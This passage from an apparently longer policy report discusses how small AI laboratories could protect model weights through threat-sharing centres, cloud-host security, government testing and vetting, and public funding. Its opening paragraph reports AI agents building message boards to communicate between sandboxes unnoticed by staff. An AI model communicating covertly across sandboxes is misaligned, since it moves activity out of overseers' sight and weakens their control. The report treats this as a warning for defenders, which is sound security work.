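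OpenAI's agents, for example, built message boards where they left one another messages. No single patch would have fixed this, but another developer that heard about the boards could have checked whether its own sandboxes shared a service that agents could write to. OpenAI's staff did not recognise the boards as a warning, so a sharing centre would have to ask members to report any unexplained communication between sandboxes, even if it looks harmless.

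### American plans and legal risks

The Trump administration proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) in July 2025. In February 2026, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that talks were continuing and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced the launch of a private body with the same name, which is separate from the government's plan.

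IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's information-sharing centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* against creating a new centre for AI threats. Mitch and colleagues also suggest that AI developers could form a group within IT-ISAC. They would support a new body only if developers clearly wanted one, because companies have made little use of many earlier government platforms.

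The government has moved faster on software flaws. In July 2026 it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks reports of flaws, removes duplicates and coordinates repairs. It cannot order a company to fix anything, and at launch the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. The sixty-person laboratory would benefit if its suppliers repaired their software sooner, but Gold Eagle is not designed to find keys that engineers leave in public code.

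Companies also worry that information they share could be used against them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly protects them from liability when they share signs of an attack or ways to defend against it. Congress has extended the act only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has voted to extend it through 2035, but Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Mitch and colleagues want Congress to make clear that the law covers AI developers and AI-specific vulnerabilities. Otherwise, a company's lawyers might doubt whether the law protects a report about an agent's odd behaviour.

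Antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree among themselves, is another concern. Two developers that exchange details of an attack are unlikely to harm their customers, but if they also agree not to release models until both have better sandboxes, they are restricting competition, even if they have a good reason. A former federal council protected participants who discussed incidents as a group, but its replacement does not, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Without such protection, companies will probably share only safe technical details and avoid discussing why their defences failed.

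### Warnings that nobody has time to read

Even legally safe warnings are of little use to a company that can't process them. If the laboratory received 200 a day and each took five minutes to check, checking them all would take nearly 17 hours of work a day, or about two full-time people. Mitch and colleagues warn that too much information can cause a company to miss the item that would have stopped an attack. They also cite a 2019 survey of organisations that use threat intelligence, in which only 17% of respondents called a sharing centre their main source.

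Software can handle some shared information, for example by loading a list of hostile addresses into a firewall. An assessment of which developers a foreign state is targeting needs a human reader, but perhaps only a few times a year. One person from industry told the RAND researchers that the government shares too few such assessments and too much technical data that companies can get elsewhere. A small laboratory would have the most trouble with descriptions of attackers' methods, because someone has to work out what those methods mean for its own systems.

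The SAFE proposal includes publishing ready-made tests, detection rules and recommended settings, a better format for small companies. An engineer could run a test for shared services in an afternoon without knowing the history behind it. But specialists, most of whom work for large companies, would have to write the tests. The Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange warnings privately, and turning some of these into public tests would help outsiders more than admitting them to the meetings.

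### What a cloud host protects

The large cloud hosts divide security between themselves and their customers, an arrangement known as shared responsibility. Broadly, the host protects the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers' systems separate. The customer protects what it puts there and decides who can log in. The exact division depends on the service. A customer that rents bare machines has to update the operating system itself, while the host usually does this for a managed service.

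For the sixty-person laboratory's weights, the division would look roughly like this.

| | What the host does | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and machines | Guards them and destroys old disks | Protects its own offices and laptops |
| Other customers | Keeps their systems separate | Decides whether to pay for dedicated machines |
| Encryption | Supplies the tools | Decides who can use the keys |
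| Accounts | Offers multifactor login and temporary access | Requires both, and removes people who leave |
| Outgoing data | Supplies limits and logs | Sets the limits and reads the logs |
| Code | Repairs its own services | Repairs its training and serving software |
| Staff | Vets the host's employees | Vets the laboratory's employees |

The laboratory benefits a lot from this arrangement, since it could hardly afford to guard a data centre itself. But suppose one of its engineers leaves a key to the weights in public code, as employees at many of the companies Wiz studied did with other credentials. A thief who uses the key looks like the engineer to the host, so the host could meet all its own responsibilities and still hand over the weights.

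Hosts could prevent some of these losses by choosing safer defaults. They could require multifactor login and limit outgoing data unless a customer turned these protections off. They could also block addresses that a sharing centre had identified as hostile, which would spare thousands of customers from doing it themselves. These measures would help most at companies where nobody knows which settings to change.

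The laboratory also has to trust the host's employees. Confidential computing reduces this need by processing data in a sealed part of the hardware, where even an administrator cannot easily read it. Mitch and colleagues reported in 2025 that new AI chips supported confidential computing but that nobody had used it at the scale needed to train and serve frontier models.

### Many laboratories on one host

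If many developers use the same few hosts, one break-in could expose all of them. Suppose 20 laboratories run their own data centres, and each has a 5% chance a year of losing its weights through a weakness there. On average, one theft will occur each year. If they all move to a host with a 1% chance a year of a break-in that exposes every customer, the average falls to 0.2 thefts a year, but if a break-in happens, all 20 lose their weights at once.

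Twenty simultaneous thefts of customer records are about 20 times as bad as one, but 20 thefts of model weights may be less than 20 times as bad, because a thief who already has one model near the frontier gains less from another like it. For weights, the chance that at least one model is stolen matters more than the number stolen, and that chance falls from 64% to 1%.

These figures overstate the benefit of shared hosting because they leave out the laboratories' own security failures. Suppose each laboratory also has a 4% chance of losing its weights through leaked keys or dishonest staff, wherever it keeps them. Moving to the host then reduces the chance of at least one theft only from 84% to 56%. A host that holds 20 valuable models would also attract more capable attackers than any one laboratory did. The move is still worthwhile in this example, but most of the remaining risk comes from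 the laboratories.

### Government testers, intelligence and vetting

Mitch and colleagues propose several kinds of government help for AI developers in case policymakers don't want to impose security rules. One is free penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into an organisation's systems. The government already offers this to defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and the researchers would extend it to American frontier developers.

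Government testers can use classified knowledge of how foreign intelligence services work, and they can spend longer on each test. CISA's team once spent eight months on a single federal agency, whereas commercial tests typically last two or three months. But at eight months per developer, a team could test only three developers in two years. Government teams are already short of staff, and CISA's team lost people in 2025.

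Some developers may also hesitate to show the government their weaknesses. As a first step, Mitch and colleagues suggest "purple teaming", in which testers work openly with the company's defenders. The sixty-person laboratory has no defenders, but its engineers would probably learn a lot by taking part.

Government help with vetting could fill a gap in the SL5 standard. The most thorough option is to give security clearances to researchers in sensitive roles, but only US citizens are eligible. The government could instead do background checks without granting clearances, which might cover foreign staff but would need new legal authority. Or the company could submit names to an agency that answers only "pass" or "fail" on matters such as ties to foreign intelligence. High-risk chemical plants once had their staff screened against a terrorism watchlist, which identified at least ten people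 with suspected links.

The pass-or-fail check suits a small company best because it needs almost no staff. It could wrongly exclude someone because of an outdated record, so employees would need a way to appeal. It would also miss an engineer with a clean record who wanted money.

The government could share threat intelligence with AI developers by clearing some of their employees to read secret reports or by sending out tearlines. Cleared employees need a secure reading room and can't tell most of their colleagues what they learned. Tearlines are less detailed but much more practical for a company with sixty people. Mitch and colleagues also recommend a single contact agency for AI developers, because interviewees found the number of agencies confusing. The government does not seem to have settled on one. CISA helps run Gold Eagle but was missing from the White House's AI task force in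 October 2026, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

### A national security sprint

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a more ambitious plan from the think tank IFP, would have the White House coordinate defence, intelligence, energy and science agencies for two to three years to develop the tools that SL5 requires. The tools would be made ready, but nobody would have to use them yet, so developing them would not slow AI development.

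The plan covers hardware, software, staff, buildings and combined security operations. For instance, the NSA would help frontier developers and the largest cloud companies look for weaknesses in their software. Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would carry out "live-fire" attacks on strategically important AI systems. They would use previously unknown software flaws, break into buildings, and log in with employees' credentials to see how much damage a dishonest insider could do.

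The most expensive part is a set of government-owned data centres built to SL5, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. The first would be small pilot sites where developers could run finished models but not train large ones. IFP suggests that these sites could also house models in an emergency, if the models turn out to need protection after training.

That last idea could help the sixty-person laboratory more than anything else in the plan. If the laboratory discovered in the final week of training that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, it could move the weights to a pilot site long before it could build adequate defences of its own. It would still have to find and delete every other copy, and the move would not protect what its researchers know.

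| Type of help | Who would qualify | Who would pay | What the laboratory would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tearlines | Developers in contact with the lead agency | Government | Someone to search its records |
| Penetration tests | American frontier developers | Government | People to fix what the testers find |
| Vetting | Staff in sensitive roles | Probably both | Someone to decide who gets access |
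| Sprint tools | Mainly frontier developers and large cloud companies | Government | Engineers to install them |
| SL5 data centre | Models important to national security | Mainly government | Control over other copies |

Neither proposal defines precisely who would qualify. If the government used the revenue thresholds in the state laws, the laboratory would earn too little to qualify for help, just as it earns too little for the security duties to apply. Foreign developers such as Mistral and Cohere would presumably have to ask their own governments.

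### The August 2026 appeal

On 27 August 2026, the day after publishing its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI released an open letter signed by more than 100 organisations. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, several banks and many security companies (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale*). They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common within months and that defenders had limited time to prepare.

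In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories argue that AI can give more defenders the skills of a specialist. They ask frontier developers to provide model access, "significant funding", training and practical support. They also want security companies to make AI defences easy to install, and governments to pay for essential services that can't protect themselves. They say every organisation should use cheaper models for broad checks and keep the most capable ones for the hardest problems.

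The letter contains no deadlines, spending pledges or measurable targets, Riley notes, citing Axios. It also gives priority to hospitals, water companies and other critical infrastructure, and doesn't mention small AI developers. The June executive order has similar priorities. It gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of who should get help with tools and, where appropriate, frontier models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). These priorities are reasonable because an attack on a hospital can kill people the same day. But a small developer with a dangerous model could easily be overlooked.

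A week later, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI to help state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations use AI to defend themselves. The announcement gave no results, as expected at the start of a pilot.

Measured results are generally scarce. IFP cites a rise in the share of companies using AI-powered security management from 17% in May 2023 to 55% in August 2024, but this doesn't show how many attacks the tools prevented. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the July attack in hours instead of days, which is better evidence that AI saves skilled labour. However, this was after the break-in, and the company already had people who knew what to ask. The pilot could produce more useful evidence if it recorded how long similar organisations took to detect and stop simulated attacks with and without the tools.

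### Dependence and public money

A small developer that uses a larger developer's model for defence has to show a competitor its logs and perhaps its code. The competitor could also raise the price or withdraw access. An open-weight model on the small developer's own machines, like the one Hugging Face used, avoids both problems if someone has set it up in advance.

Depending on the government also has risks, because officials who test a company's defences may later decide what it can release. According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), by July 2026 the White House had restricted one Anthropic release through an export-control ban, since lifted, and had asked OpenAI to limit one of its own. A company that fears such restrictions might hide its worst weaknesses from the people best able to fix them. A written agreement that testers will not pass their findings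 to regulators would encourage openness, but the public might then never learn that a dangerous model was badly protected. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the findings confidential for a fixed period, then report any serious flaw the company had not repaired.

Anonymity is also harder to protect in a small sector. An anonymous report from a hospital could have come from any of thousands, but if only six companies have models of a certain size, the other five may recognise the sixth from a description of its training cluster. Companies can reduce this problem by sharing a test or a detection rule instead of an account of what led to it.

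The objection to spending public money on private companies is strongest for the richest ones. OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for ordinary security themselves, and a subsidy might replace money they would have spent anyway. They have a better claim to government help that they can't buy, such as classified warnings and testers who know how foreign intelligence services work.

By contrast, the laboratory in the earlier insurance example saved only $3 million a year from its $10 million programme, because most of the benefit went to other people. A public contribution of slightly more than $7 million a year would make the programme worth buying. To stop the laboratory from spending the money on more researchers, the government could provide testers and a share of a monitoring desk instead of cash. It could withdraw both if the laboratory did not fix the problems they found.
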